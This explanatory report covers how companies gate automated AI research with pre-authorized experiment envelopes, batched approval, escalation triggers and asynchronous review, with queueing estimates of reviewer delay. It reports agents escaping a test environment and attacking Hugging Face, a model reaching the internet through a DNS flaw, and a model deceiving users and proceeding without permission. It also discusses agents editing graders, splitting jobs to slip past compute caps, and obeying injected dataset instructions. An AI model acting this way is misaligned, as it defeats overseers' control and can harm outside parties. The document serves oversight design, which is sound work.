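# Pre-authorized experiments and asynchronous review in automated AI research

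## How automated AI research waits for human approval

Automated AI research uses AI systems to do part of the work of building and studying other AI systems. Most of it is done by research agents, which are AI systems that plan, write and run machine-learning experiments over many steps with little human input. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that develop the most capable models, both use such agents and publish figures on how much work the agents do. The agents work fast and at any hour, but the people responsible for them do not, so when a rule requires a human decision before the next step, the work stops until someone reads the request.

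Companies can shorten that wait by approving budgets and whole classes of experiment in advance, deciding on requests in batches, calling a person only when a run looks abnormal, or letting work continue while a person reviews it. Each method saves some time but gives up some oversight, and both amounts are easy to misjudge.

### From an idea to a result

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. A day of work with a research agent includes all four, usually more than once.

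Suppose a researcher suspects that a small language model would learn faster if it saw its training text in a different order. In the morning she describes the idea to an agent. The agent reads the team's existing code and proposes six short training runs, three with the old order and three with the new. A run is one execution of an experiment or training job on a computing cluster. The runs are paired, one with each order, and each pair uses a different random starting point so that a lucky start isn't mistaken for a real improvement. The agent writes the code, tests it on a tiny sample, fixes a bug and submits the jobs. While they run, it monitors the model's error rate and restarts a job when a machine fails. In the afternoon it compares the results, draws a plot and reports in a short note that the new order helped in two of the three pairs and that a larger test would settle the question.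 The researcher then decides whether to run the larger test.

The human researcher still makes most of the decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) sorts the work that the company's staff hand to agents into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents produced.

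### Where a person may have to approve

Prior approval means that a human must agree to a run or action before it starts. A company can require it at four points in automated AI research.

The most familiar approval point is the start of a run. Processors cost money, other teams want them, and a badly specified job wastes them, so a team lead may want to see a request before the cluster accepts it. The reasons are mostly budget and priority, although what the run trains a model to do can also matter.

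An agent may also need permission to act outside its sandbox, the isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and systems it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, Codex may read files, edit those under one designated folder and run local commands within the sandbox. Anything else needs the user's approval, though much of it is trivial, such as a network call or a simple script. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions crossed the sandbox boundary. Under manual approval, each of these would have interrupted someone, which is why long background sessions are often impossible in that mode. OpenAI now lets an automated reviewer, a separate AI model, make most of these decisions.

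Launching a large training run is a more serious decision, especially if it uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model receives rewards for outcomes and often uses tools along the way. People at OpenAI decide whether to scale a system up, pause it or deploy it. The company tightened its controls after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and on 7 August it confined its new Astra model to research environments with higher security. In the following week, the processors allotted to Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59.2 percent. The allotment to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, so very little hardware stood idle.

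The last decision is whether to put a new model to use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) pairs research with containment in sandboxes, internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment with protection against misuse. Internal deployment matters most for automated research, because a model that a company gives to its own researchers may become their next research agent.

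Requests at these four points differ greatly in number and importance. Sandbox requests number in the hundreds and almost all are harmless, while decisions to deploy a model are far rarer and never trivial. The rare sandbox request that could do serious damage is difficult to handle because it looks like the others.

### OpenAI's figures on agent work and human intervention

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, the agents' total runtime had been less than the total hours people worked. But in the six months to mid-August, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

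OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up of 18 November under the same main title, estimates how often agents finish tasks on their own. Between March and October the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that required code to serve models to users. The gap between monitoring and launching matters for approval, since changing the approval rules will not free the people who are present at the start of a run because the agent would otherwise get the launch wrong.

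The amount of parallel work has grown faster than the success rate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), which draws on the same document, reports that agent runtime reached 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the May level. That is about 46 hours a day, equivalent to nearly six agents running throughout an eight-hour day or nearly two running around the clock. At their daily peak, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once, and more than a tenth had at least sixteen, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The 5.7 figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 3.1, because OpenAI measured the 3.1 against human labor across the whole organization.

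All these numbers are OpenAI's own, about its own staff and product, and the company attaches several cautions to them. An AI classifier judged the sessions behind the September figures on success and intervention, and OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) noted that the November gains may be due partly to better models and partly to researchers' choice of what to delegate. Anthropic's comparable figure, that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, is based partly on Claude's own ratings.

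Runtime is also a poor measure of research done. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the 3.1 workdays of effort as more than three days of research output, which is a different claim. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objected that OpenAI had not shown any such gain in scientific output, and that the record number of experiments per researcher in August coincided with a large increase in computing power. Infobae reported that staff interviewed by OpenAI complained of low-quality work that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

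An intervention is also different from an approval. OpenAI presents its interventions as steering, where a person corrects the course of a task, for example by telling an agent that it has picked the wrong baseline. An approval gives the agent permission to do something, such as download a file. The intervention rate therefore measures how often agents needed people, not how long they waited.

### Latency, reviewer time and depth

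Discussions of "the cost of human review" tend to run together three quantities that can move separately.

Approval latency is the time between a request and the decision. Suppose the agent in the earlier example submits its larger test at 18:10 on a Tuesday, after the researcher has gone home. She opens the request at 9:10 the next morning, reads it for four minutes and approves it, so the latency is fifteen hours and four minutes.

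The reviewer worked on the request for four minutes. For the other fifteen hours it sat in a queue, which took none of her time and did nothing for safety. A colleague in another time zone could have cut the latency to ten minutes with the same four minutes of work.

The depth of the review is how much of the relevant material she examined and understood. In four minutes she may have read the agent's summary and checked the budget, but she probably did not read the code, inspect the data or look through the log of what the agent did that afternoon. Chan and colleagues define oversight as the extent to which a person understands the process and exercises informed control over it, so someone who approves a request without reading it exercises control without understanding. Accordingly, they propose separate metrics for how researchers spend their time and how effective the oversight was.

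A long wait therefore doesn't show that a review was careful, and a quick decision may be thorough if the reviewer already knows the project. The three quantities do affect each other as requests increase. If a researcher has sixteen agents that each send one request an hour, a request arrives every 3 minutes and 45 seconds on average. The researcher can't keep up while spending even four minutes on each, so either the queue grows or the reading gets shallower. Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, makes shallower reading more likely.

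### The four designs

The larger test serves as the example for all four designs. It needs 64 processors for three hours, or 192 processor-hours, and reads one internal dataset. Under individual prior approval, it runs from 9:14 to 12:14 on Wednesday. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

An envelope is a written set of limits on budget, type of experiment, access and duration, within which runs may start without individual approval. On Monday the team lead signs one for experiments on data order: at most 250 processor-hours and six hours per run, 2,000 processor-hours for the week, internal datasets only, and no network access. Tuesday's run is within these limits, so it starts at 18:10 and ends at 21:10, and the agent can begin a follow-up the same evening. The lead spent an hour on the envelope, and the weekly budget allows only ten runs of this size. That is six minutes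 per run, compared with four minutes for individual approval, so an envelope saves her time only when it covers many runs. She reviewed the type of experiment, but nobody reviewed this particular run.

Under batched approval, a person decides on waiting requests in groups at set times, and the work waits until then. The lead holds sessions at 9:00 and 16:00. She reviews the 18:10 request the next morning with eleven others and finishes all twelve by 9:30. The run starts then, a little later than under individual approval. Her time per request falls to two and a half minutes, and because she sees the requests together, she can notice that two agents are about to test the same thing. A request filed at 15:55 would have waited about half an hour. Batching shortens the wait only when requests would otherwise wait longer than the gap between sessions.

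Escalation means passing a run or action to a human because it met a stated trigger. Suppose a run starts at 18:10 while software watches for a few conditions, such as a budget overrun or an attempt to contact a machine outside the cluster. At 19:05 the job tries to download a file from a public site. The software suspends it and alerts the researcher on duty, who spends ten minutes reading the log, points the job to an internal copy of the file and lets it resume at 19:30. It ends at 21:35. If no trigger had fired, nobody would have looked at the run. Escalation lets the reviewer examine a few runs in some depth, but it works only if the triggers pick out the runs that need review.

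Asynchronous review takes place while a run proceeds or after it ends, so it does not hold up the work. The run again starts at 18:10 and ends at 21:10. At 9:00 on Wednesday, almost fifteen hours after the start, the researcher spends 25 minutes on the code, settings and logs, a closer look than under any of the other designs. If she finds a mistake in the data order, she discards the result and loses 192 processor-hours. If the job copied private data to an outside server at 18:20, her review comes too late to prevent it. Detection lag is the time between a harmful action and the moment when someone able to stop it learns of it. Asynchronous review accepts some detection lag in exchange for zero latency.

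Companies combine these designs. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in October 2026 sends the recent activity of its most advanced RL runs and internal Codex sessions to an AI reviewer at the end of each turn, and the company is moving toward checks at most 30 minutes apart, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. An agent investigates flagged cases, and human responders receive an alert if a case may need intervention. In September, a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later while the run was still under way, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported. This was escalation because a trigger summoned the person, but the review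 was also asynchronous because the run did not need permission to continue.

The word "batch" causes particular confusion because it can describe either approving proposed runs or reviewing finished ones. The lead might spend the same half hour on Wednesday morning on the same twelve items with every run already complete, which would be asynchronous review on a schedule. Batched approval lets her refuse a bad run before it uses a processor or touches a file, while batched review lets her throw out its results, repair what it damaged and tighten the rules for the next one. A company that announces a daily batch review of its agents' experiments may mean either. If it means approval, the agents can lose a night's work because their proposed runs have to wait for the session.

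## Writing and enforcing an experiment envelope

An envelope has to specify in advance what each run may cost, what it may train, what it can access and who can stop it, so that a reviewer doesn't have to ask each time. The team lead in the data-order example wrote her limits in an hour. Enforcing them is harder, because each limit needs software that rejects runs that violate it, and some of the limits people care about most are hard to express in a form that software can check.

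### The parts of an envelope

Here is a fuller envelope for the same kind of work. It is invented, as are all the figures worked out from it below.

| Part | Invented limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per run | 200 GPU-hours | Job scheduler |
| Compute in total | 5,000 GPU-hours a week | Job scheduler |
| Type of experiment | Changes to data order, learning rate and random seed; no reinforcement learning | Comparison with an approved template |
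| Models | Language models of up to 3 billion parameters | Comparison with an approved template |
| Data | Two named internal datasets, read-only | Sandbox |
| Network | No internet | Sandbox |
| Tools | Command line, plotting, job submission | Sandbox and authorization check |
| Protected parts | Graders, monitors, logs, the envelope itself | Sandbox and authorization check |
| Expiry | 14 days after signature | Scheduler and authorization check |
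| Revocation | Team lead, deputy or security staff on call | Stop control outside the agent |

A GPU-hour, called a processor-hour in the earlier example, is one graphics processor running for one hour. Compute is the easiest part to limit because a job request normally includes the number of processors and the running time. The per-run limit caps the compute that a single mistake can waste. Mistakes can also add up over many runs, so the weekly limit caps the total.

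The type of experiment is harder to check automatically. A colleague would understand "experiments on data order", but a scheduler can't tell whether a run fits that description. The team can instead approve a template, which is a fixed training program with a short list of settings that the agent may change, each within a range. Before a run starts, a script compares the submitted program with the approved one and rejects any other difference. The drawback is that the agent has to ask for approval even when a harmless idea needs only two new lines of code.

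Model size is also a number in the settings, but people usually worry about capability, which nobody can measure before training. One possible measure is perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting how a text continues. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants common benchmarks based partly on perplexity, as part of the industry-wide limits it proposed on 30 November 2026 on how far AI may surpass human abilities. A team could test its model on a fixed text every few hours and halt the run if perplexity falls below a set level. This would miss narrow skills, because a small model trained only on attack code might become good at attacks while its perplexity on ordinary text hardly changes.

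It is safer for an envelope to name datasets than categories, since "internal data" may turn out to include customer records. OpenAI now trains frontier models with no live internet access, citing the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. A team with weaker models could allow some runs to use the network and others to read private data, as long as no run does both.

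The protected parts are the programs that score the agent's work, the monitors that watch it, the logs and the envelope. An agent can raise its score by editing the grader, and a research agent has ordinary reasons to open that file because improving evaluations is part of research. A workable rule lets the agent edit a copy, while the official score comes from a version it can't write to. For logs, OpenAI's training guidelines recommend that developers keep records of agent activity in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The envelope also needs protection because some research aims to change the software that enforces it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls the software around a model its harness and names "self-evolving harnesses" as an emerging direction. An agent assigned to improve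 its own harness could remove a limit as part of doing that task well.

Envelopes expire because the agent may change in the weeks after people approve it. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with a companion report on managing AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that agents which keep information across sessions and take in outside material can drift from the behavior people checked before deployment. An expiry date deals with slow drift, and a team can also make the envelope lapse after specific events, such as the replacement of the model behind the agent or a change to one of the datasets. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI moved in this direction after the July attack on Hugging Face by reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force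 even when no one is using them.

Revocation should be easier than approval. One person signs the envelope, but any of several people can cancel it, because a needless cancellation wastes a few hours of work and a late one can do far more damage. Revocation also has to stop work already under way. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI built a system called Control Room that stops a research workload's further model output within 35 seconds of an order. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project having its own off switch. Stopping an agent this way would not by itself stop an ordinary training job the agent had already submitted, so whoever revokes the envelope also needs the scheduler to cancel those jobs.

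### How software turns a run away

Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose that the specification of any application built around AI agents should include a "behavioral envelope", a machine-readable statement of what the application may do, where it must pause for a person, and how far it may reorganize itself. One program coordinates the agents and controls changes to the system, and another checks what passes between agents, tools and data, so that the limits do not depend on any agent's self-restraint. They demonstrate only selected parts in a prototype, so the design has little operating history. An experiment envelope needs the same separation between agents and enforcement. On a research cluster, the job scheduler, the sandbox and an authorization check enforce the envelope.

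The scheduler is the program that decides which jobs run on which machines. Suppose the agent submits a run on 64 GPUs with a time limit of three hours. The scheduler calculates that the run could use 192 GPU-hours, which is under the per-run limit of 200. It adds the 192 to the GPU-hours the team has already used this week and those reserved for running jobs, then compares the total with the weekly limit of 5,000. It also checks that the run would end before the envelope expires. If the run passes, the scheduler reserves 192 GPU-hours, starts the job, and releases any hours the job does not use. If the job is still running after three hours, the scheduler kills it, even if the agent expects a result soon.

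The reservation matters because an agent can submit forty jobs in the same second, and a scheduler that counts only past use will start all of them. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on research clusters, has an optional setting that starts a job only if it can finish within the remaining allowance. Without it, Slurm may start jobs that it later has to kill. The scheduler also has to be the only way to use the processors, and the system, not the agent, has to attach the team's name to each job. Otherwise, an agent could get around the budget by logging in to a machine directly or submitting jobs under a colleague's account.

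The sandbox enforces limits mostly by withholding access. When the agent's session starts, the system attaches the two approved datasets as read-only and provides no route to the internet and no passwords for anything else. If the agent tries to download a file, the connection fails, so no software has to judge why the agent wanted it. OpenAI combines sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate the workload from the underlying computer, and network boundaries that cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

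A line such as "no internet" is therefore true only if many settings are all correct. According to IT之家, the model that reached the internet on 20 September did so through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its research systems, which tests the restriction better than reading the settings does.

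Even a perfect sandbox can't determine whether an agent is using a permitted tool for a permitted purpose. Copying a finished model to shared storage may be routine for one model and a serious leak for another, so each such action needs its own authorization check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that software should authorize each tool call instead of trusting a broad credential issued to the agent at the start. The paper describes a call by who delegated what to whom, the operation, its target and arguments, the scope of the delegation, the time, and the material that led to the request.

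In a check built on that description, the agent could ask to copy file A to folder B. Software outside the agent holds the request and adds the missing facts: the lead signed the envelope on Monday, the main agent works under it, and a sub-agent made the request after reading a particular log. If the request and these facts fit the envelope, the software issues a permission that covers only this copy and expires after a few minutes. The storage system makes the copy only if it matches the permission, and records both the permission and the copy.

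Binding the permission to exact contents closes a common gap. Suppose a person approves a training script at 16:00 and the agent edits it at 16:05. An approval of "the job" would let the edited script run, but the edit would void an approval tied to the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. Recording what led to the request also matters, because agents act on what they read. A dataset might contain a hidden instruction to send the files elsewhere, and the agent, whose credentials are valid, might comply. Surapani and colleagues treat such an attack as a way around authorization, since the outsider who wrote the instruction uses authority that a person delegated for something else.

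An agent also must not be able to delegate more authority than it has. If the main agent has 1,000 GPU-hours and starts five sub-agents, their shares must add up to 1,000 or less. If each sub-agent received its own copy of the envelope, together they could use five times the weekly budget.

How to handle a request outside the envelope depends on why it falls outside. An attempt to edit the monitor should fail and alert someone. A request for 230 GPU-hours could go to the lead, who approves, changes or rejects it. Bengio and colleagues found that agents on several platforms already pause, present such requests in a structured form, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. The lead's approval should cover only that run and leave the envelope unchanged. Otherwise the exceptions become the new limits, and people already tend to write permission rules broader than they need. While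 the request waits, the agent can continue working inside the envelope, which accounts for much of the time saved.

The agent can also revise its plan and try again. Bengio and colleagues cite a framework from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, that lists retrying, stopping and escalating to a person as responses to a detected failure. Retrying is convenient, but it gives the agent a reason to look for the plan that passes with the least effort.

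### One project in 25 runs

Suppose the agent wants to train a single model for 5,000 GPU-hours. The scheduler rejects this as one run because it is 25 times the per-run limit. The agent then divides the training into 25 runs of 200 GPU-hours, each within the limit. Each run saves the model when it ends, and the next one loads it and continues. Together the runs use exactly the weekly allowance. Run back to back on 64 processors, they finish in a little over 78 hours without anyone having seen a request. Because the envelope lasts 14 days, the agent could continue with the next week's allowance and reach 10,000 GPU-hours.

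None of this requires bad intent. Saving and resuming jobs is normal on clusters with time limits, and an agent that gets the error message "maximum 200" will probably split the job, as a graduate student would.

The weekly limit doesn't solve the problem because it treats 25 small experiments and one large one alike. The lead could lower it to 1,000 GPU-hours, which would stop the large project but also cut the team's ordinary work by four fifths. She needs a cumulative limit per project, counted over the life of the envelope and any renewal. With a limit of 1,000 GPU-hours per project, the first five runs pass and the sixth goes to her for approval after about fifteen and a half hours, at roughly 0:40 on Tuesday. When she reads the request in the morning, she can look at the results of the first 1,000 GPU-hours before deciding about the remaining 4,000.

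The cumulative limit fails if the agent decides what counts as a project, because it could split the work into five projects of 1,000 GPU-hours and use 5,000 again. People should therefore create the project names. The scheduler should also track ancestry, so that a run that loads a saved model inherits all the compute that went into it. The lead can then apply her limit of 200 GPU-hours per run to a model together with its ancestors. She chose that limit because she wanted to look at anything bigger, and a model trained for 200 GPU-hours twice has used 400. Under this rule, the second of the 25 runs already needs her approval, and the limit of 1,000 covers separate runs that address one question, such as repeats with different random seeds. The agent could still get around these limits by training a fresh model on text that an earlier model produced, since few teams would think to count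 that as the same project.

Surapani and colleagues name enforcement while an agent runs and limits on aggregation as the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. They discuss aggregation in terms of where information comes from and where it goes. Aggregation is harder to limit in that setting than it is for compute, which can be totaled in GPU-hours. Fifty harmless reads of a database may together reveal something that no single read would, and there is no obvious unit in which to add them.

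### When an agent has to stop and ask

These limits constrain the agent from outside, but published guidance also asks for points at which the agent pauses and a person decides. Bengio and colleagues report that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority names four triggers for a pause: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behavior and boundaries set by the user. A budget is one such boundary. Microsoft told the US standards agency NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach a human reviewer, which adds low confidence to the list. A trigger is useful here only if someone can write it down before the experiment, when the result is still unknown.

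A good budget rule acts before the budget is spent. If the scheduler alerts the lead when a run has used 160 of its 200 GPU-hours, the remaining 40 give her about 37 minutes to respond on a 64-GPU run. She probably won't answer at three in the morning, so at 200 GPU-hours the scheduler should save the model and suspend the run instead of killing it. The run can then wait for her decision without losing work. The rule can't determine whether the run deserves more compute, because that depends on its results so far.

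Irreversible actions can go on a list too. Deleting or overwriting data, sending anything outside the company and publishing are obvious entries, and the team can shorten the list by making actions reversible. Bengio and colleagues describe "undo stacks", a Google Cloud idea that groups an agent's actions into chunks an operator can reverse as a unit. Some irreversible actions in research look routine. For example, an agent might open a file containing the answers to a test that the team was saving for a final evaluation, and that evaluation could then never be fair for that agent. The team has to think of such cases one by one, and it will miss some.

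Low confidence is much harder to use as a trigger for asking in research. An agent can be unsure what an experiment will show or unsure whether it is allowed to run it. Uncertainty about the result is the reason for running an experiment, so a rule that triggers on it would stop every run worth doing. A useful rule has to concern permission or scope, such as requiring the agent to ask when it can't tell whether a dataset is one of the two approved ones. The rule also depends on the agent noticing and reporting its own doubt. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic measurements in which agents checked in with users more often as tasks became more complex, but models differ. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on why OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the report, the model was more deceptive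 than its predecessor and also pushed ahead on tasks without asking the user for permission. A team that relied on a stop-and-ask instruction would have lost some of its oversight by upgrading to that model.

OpenAI has a rule for uncertainty that relies on the judgment of the staff responding to an alert, not on the agent's. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is easy to write in advance, but it interrupts work unnecessarily whenever a harmless alert takes longer than that to clear.

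Detecting outliers requires a normal range. A new experiment has no such range for its results, but it does for its conduct, so the envelope can limit conduct. For example, a data-order run should read two datasets, write to one folder and never try to open a network connection, whatever its results. An unexpected result, such as an error rate that falls by half, could be a discovery, or it could come from a bug or an agent that has found the answers. If the run has already finished, it is too late to stop it, but the team can write a rule that no follow-up starts from such a result until a person has looked at it.

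High stakes are the hardest trigger to define in advance, because the stakes often depend on what the experiment finds. Teams can partly avoid this problem by approving research in stages. The envelope covers the work up to a certain point, and reviewers decide on the next stage once there is new evidence.

### Decisions people want to keep out of any envelope

OpenAI treats wider use of a new model inside the company as such a point. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company had introduced for Astra a mandatory alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model acts as people intend, before broader internal deployment. His general reason is that safeguards must stay ahead of capabilities, and that the company will slow or stop work when they don't. An envelope also can't cover this decision because the evaluation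 results that should settle it come from the finished model, so they don't exist when the training run is approved. The consequences of a mistake also grow at this step, since employees can then give the model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, as IT之家 noted.

A gate like this could still become another automatic check if it required only a passing score. OpenAI also describes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to a new stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves open how often people outside the project look at the evidence before the decision.

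On 29 September OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page summarizes the post as initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Some of the recommendations need people, such as manual review of training data alongside cleanup by AI agents. Others are limits that a team can set in advance. The guidelines recommend that developers track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested and set thresholds that block progress. They also recommend a live monitoring system that catches nearly all misaligned actions, contacts someone on call and pauses the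 run automatically.

Most of this could be written into an experiment envelope, because the post calls for strong evidence before and during training but reserves few individual decisions for a person. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. thezvi thought full implementation would be far ahead of current practice but doubted whether it would be enough.

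OpenAI has acted more cautiously on very large runs. After the July attack, it assessed paused workloads one at a time before letting them resume, although approving them by class would have been faster. By mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about the model's behavior and the safeguards, according to Help Net Security. The 30 November proposal would apply the same approach to the whole industry. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI argues that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Anews also reported that OpenAI has a commercial reason, because its September pause hurt its competitive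 position and it wants common standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

The Singapore Consensus, which Bengio and colleagues present as a consensus on research priorities rather than policy, has no fixed list of decisions reserved for people. Its companion report accepts that people can't approve every action of an agent that takes thousands, and it asks for human decisions at defined points that depend on risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with looser requirements for agents that prove reliable. Under this approach, a decision stays outside the envelope until there is a record that justifies moving it in. That works for sandbox requests, which come in the hundreds and soon produce a record, but it works badly for decisions such as wider internal deployment, which a company makes a few times a year about a different model each time.

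The Consensus also warns that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself. An automated reviewer is a poor judge of a research agent's proposal to change an automated reviewer. That is a strong reason to keep such changes outside any envelope, even when each one is small.

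Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, instead tells researchers to remove themselves from the loop wherever results are easy to measure. His advice is sound for much of the work in this section's example. If a fixed program scores every model on text that the agent can't see, a person who approves each data-order run mostly adds delay, because a bad idea will show up in the scores before she would catch it. OpenAI's gate doesn't directly contradict this, since nobody claims that a model's alignment is easy to measure.

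The disagreement is about how much a good measurement justifies. A score measures the result of a run, not what the agent did to get it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July broke out of a test environment whose purpose was to produce a score. Karpathy's condition is therefore a good reason to let the agent choose the next small experiment, but a weak reason to relax the limits on networks, data and graders. For those limits, the size of the possible damage matters more than how well the result can be measured.

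## Calculating the waiting time each design removes

An envelope or a trigger saves time only if requests would otherwise wait, and how long they wait depends heavily on how busy the reviewer is. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of the wait. The inputs below are invented unless a source is cited.

### One reviewer and a line of requests

The simplest model has one reviewer who takes requests in the order they arrive. Requests come at random moments but at a steady average rate. Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If λ requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can finish μ per hour, the mean time from request to decision is

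T = 1 / (μ − λ)

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes on average, so the reviewer can finish four an hour, and the agents send 3.6 an hour. The mean time is then 1 / (4 − 3.6) = 2.5 hours. The reviewer reads for 15 minutes of that, and for the other two and a quarter hours the request sits in line. Small changes in the number of requests make a large difference when the reviewer is this busy:

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a decision |
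|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 75% | 1 hour |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 hours |
| 3.8 | 95% | 5 hours |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 10 hours |

At four requests an hour, the line grows without limit.

Long waits build up because requests arrive in clusters and a busy reviewer recovers slowly. At 3.6 requests an hour, the reviewer has six spare minutes in each hour. If four extra requests arrive together, they add an hour of reading, which takes ten hours to work off, and another cluster will probably arrive before then. A reviewer at half load would catch up in two hours. Quiet spells don't make up for busy ones, because the reviewer can't read requests before they are sent.

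Growth in agent work quickly uses up reviewers' spare time. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and warns of bottlenecks if review doesn't keep pace. In the model, a reviewer who receives 0.45 requests an hour decides in 17 minutes on average. After an eightfold rise to 3.6 requests an hour, the average is two and a half hours.

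Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows for any pattern of review times. The time in line before reading starts is the product of three factors:

time in line = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × mean review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² measures how much review times vary. In the example the factors are 9, 1 and 15 minutes, which gives the same two and a quarter hours. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the middle factor would be one half and the time in line would be 68 minutes. A few very long reviews increase the time in line, because they delay everything behind them.

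Requests that come back for another review also add to the reviewer's load. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that reviewers at Bashi AI, a London financial software startup, asked for changes on 5.2 percent of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a team can review before merging. If 5.2 percent of the requests in the example came back after each review, the reviewer would be busy 95 percent of the time, and the mean time to a final decision would rise from 2.5 to 5.2 hours.

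### The same requests with an envelope or triggers

If an envelope covers 80 percent of the requests, those runs start at once and the other 0.72 requests an hour go to the reviewer. Their mean time to a decision falls to 1 / (4 − 0.72) hours, or about 18 minutes. Without the envelope, two reviewers sharing all 3.6 requests an hour would take almost the same time, 19 minutes on average, and a person would still read every request. The envelope therefore saves the salary of a second reviewer as well as time.

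The 18 minutes are probably optimistic, because teams write envelopes around routine work and leave the reviewer with requests that take longer to read. If the remaining requests take 45 minutes each, the mean time is about 1.6 hours, and the envelope has removed 80 percent of the requests but only 40 percent of the reading. However, the mean time without the envelope would then also be longer than 2.5 hours. If a fifth of the requests took 45 minutes and the average was 15, the others took seven and a half, and Bartolucci and Vivo's formula gives about 4.75 hours. The envelope therefore still cuts the time by almost two thirds.

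Under escalation, only the stopped runs wait. If triggers stop 5 percent of runs and each case takes 45 minutes to resolve, a stopped run waits 52 minutes on average, or less than three minutes averaged over all runs. If badly tuned triggers stop 30 percent of runs, the average wait for a stopped run rises to almost four hours. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes an architecture for enforcing rules on AI agents, also treats escalations as a queue and concludes that an escalation rule cannot be set independently of the staff who answer it.

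Besanson also wants each escalation to have a deadline, based on how long people can undo the action before costs grow. If no one answers by then, the software treats the action as denied. In his example, a large purchase order lapses after ten minutes. In a queue where answers take 2.5 hours on average, only about 6 percent of requests would get one within ten minutes, and the software would deny the rest.

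### Nights and batches

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer is on duty whenever a request arrives. Suppose instead that reviewers work eight hours a day and agents send requests at a steady rate around the clock. Two thirds of the requests then arrive while the office is closed and wait an average of eight hours for it to open. The average across all requests is 5.3 hours, not counting time spent in line. If reviewers also take weekends off, the average rises to 15.2 hours, mostly because of the 64 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning.

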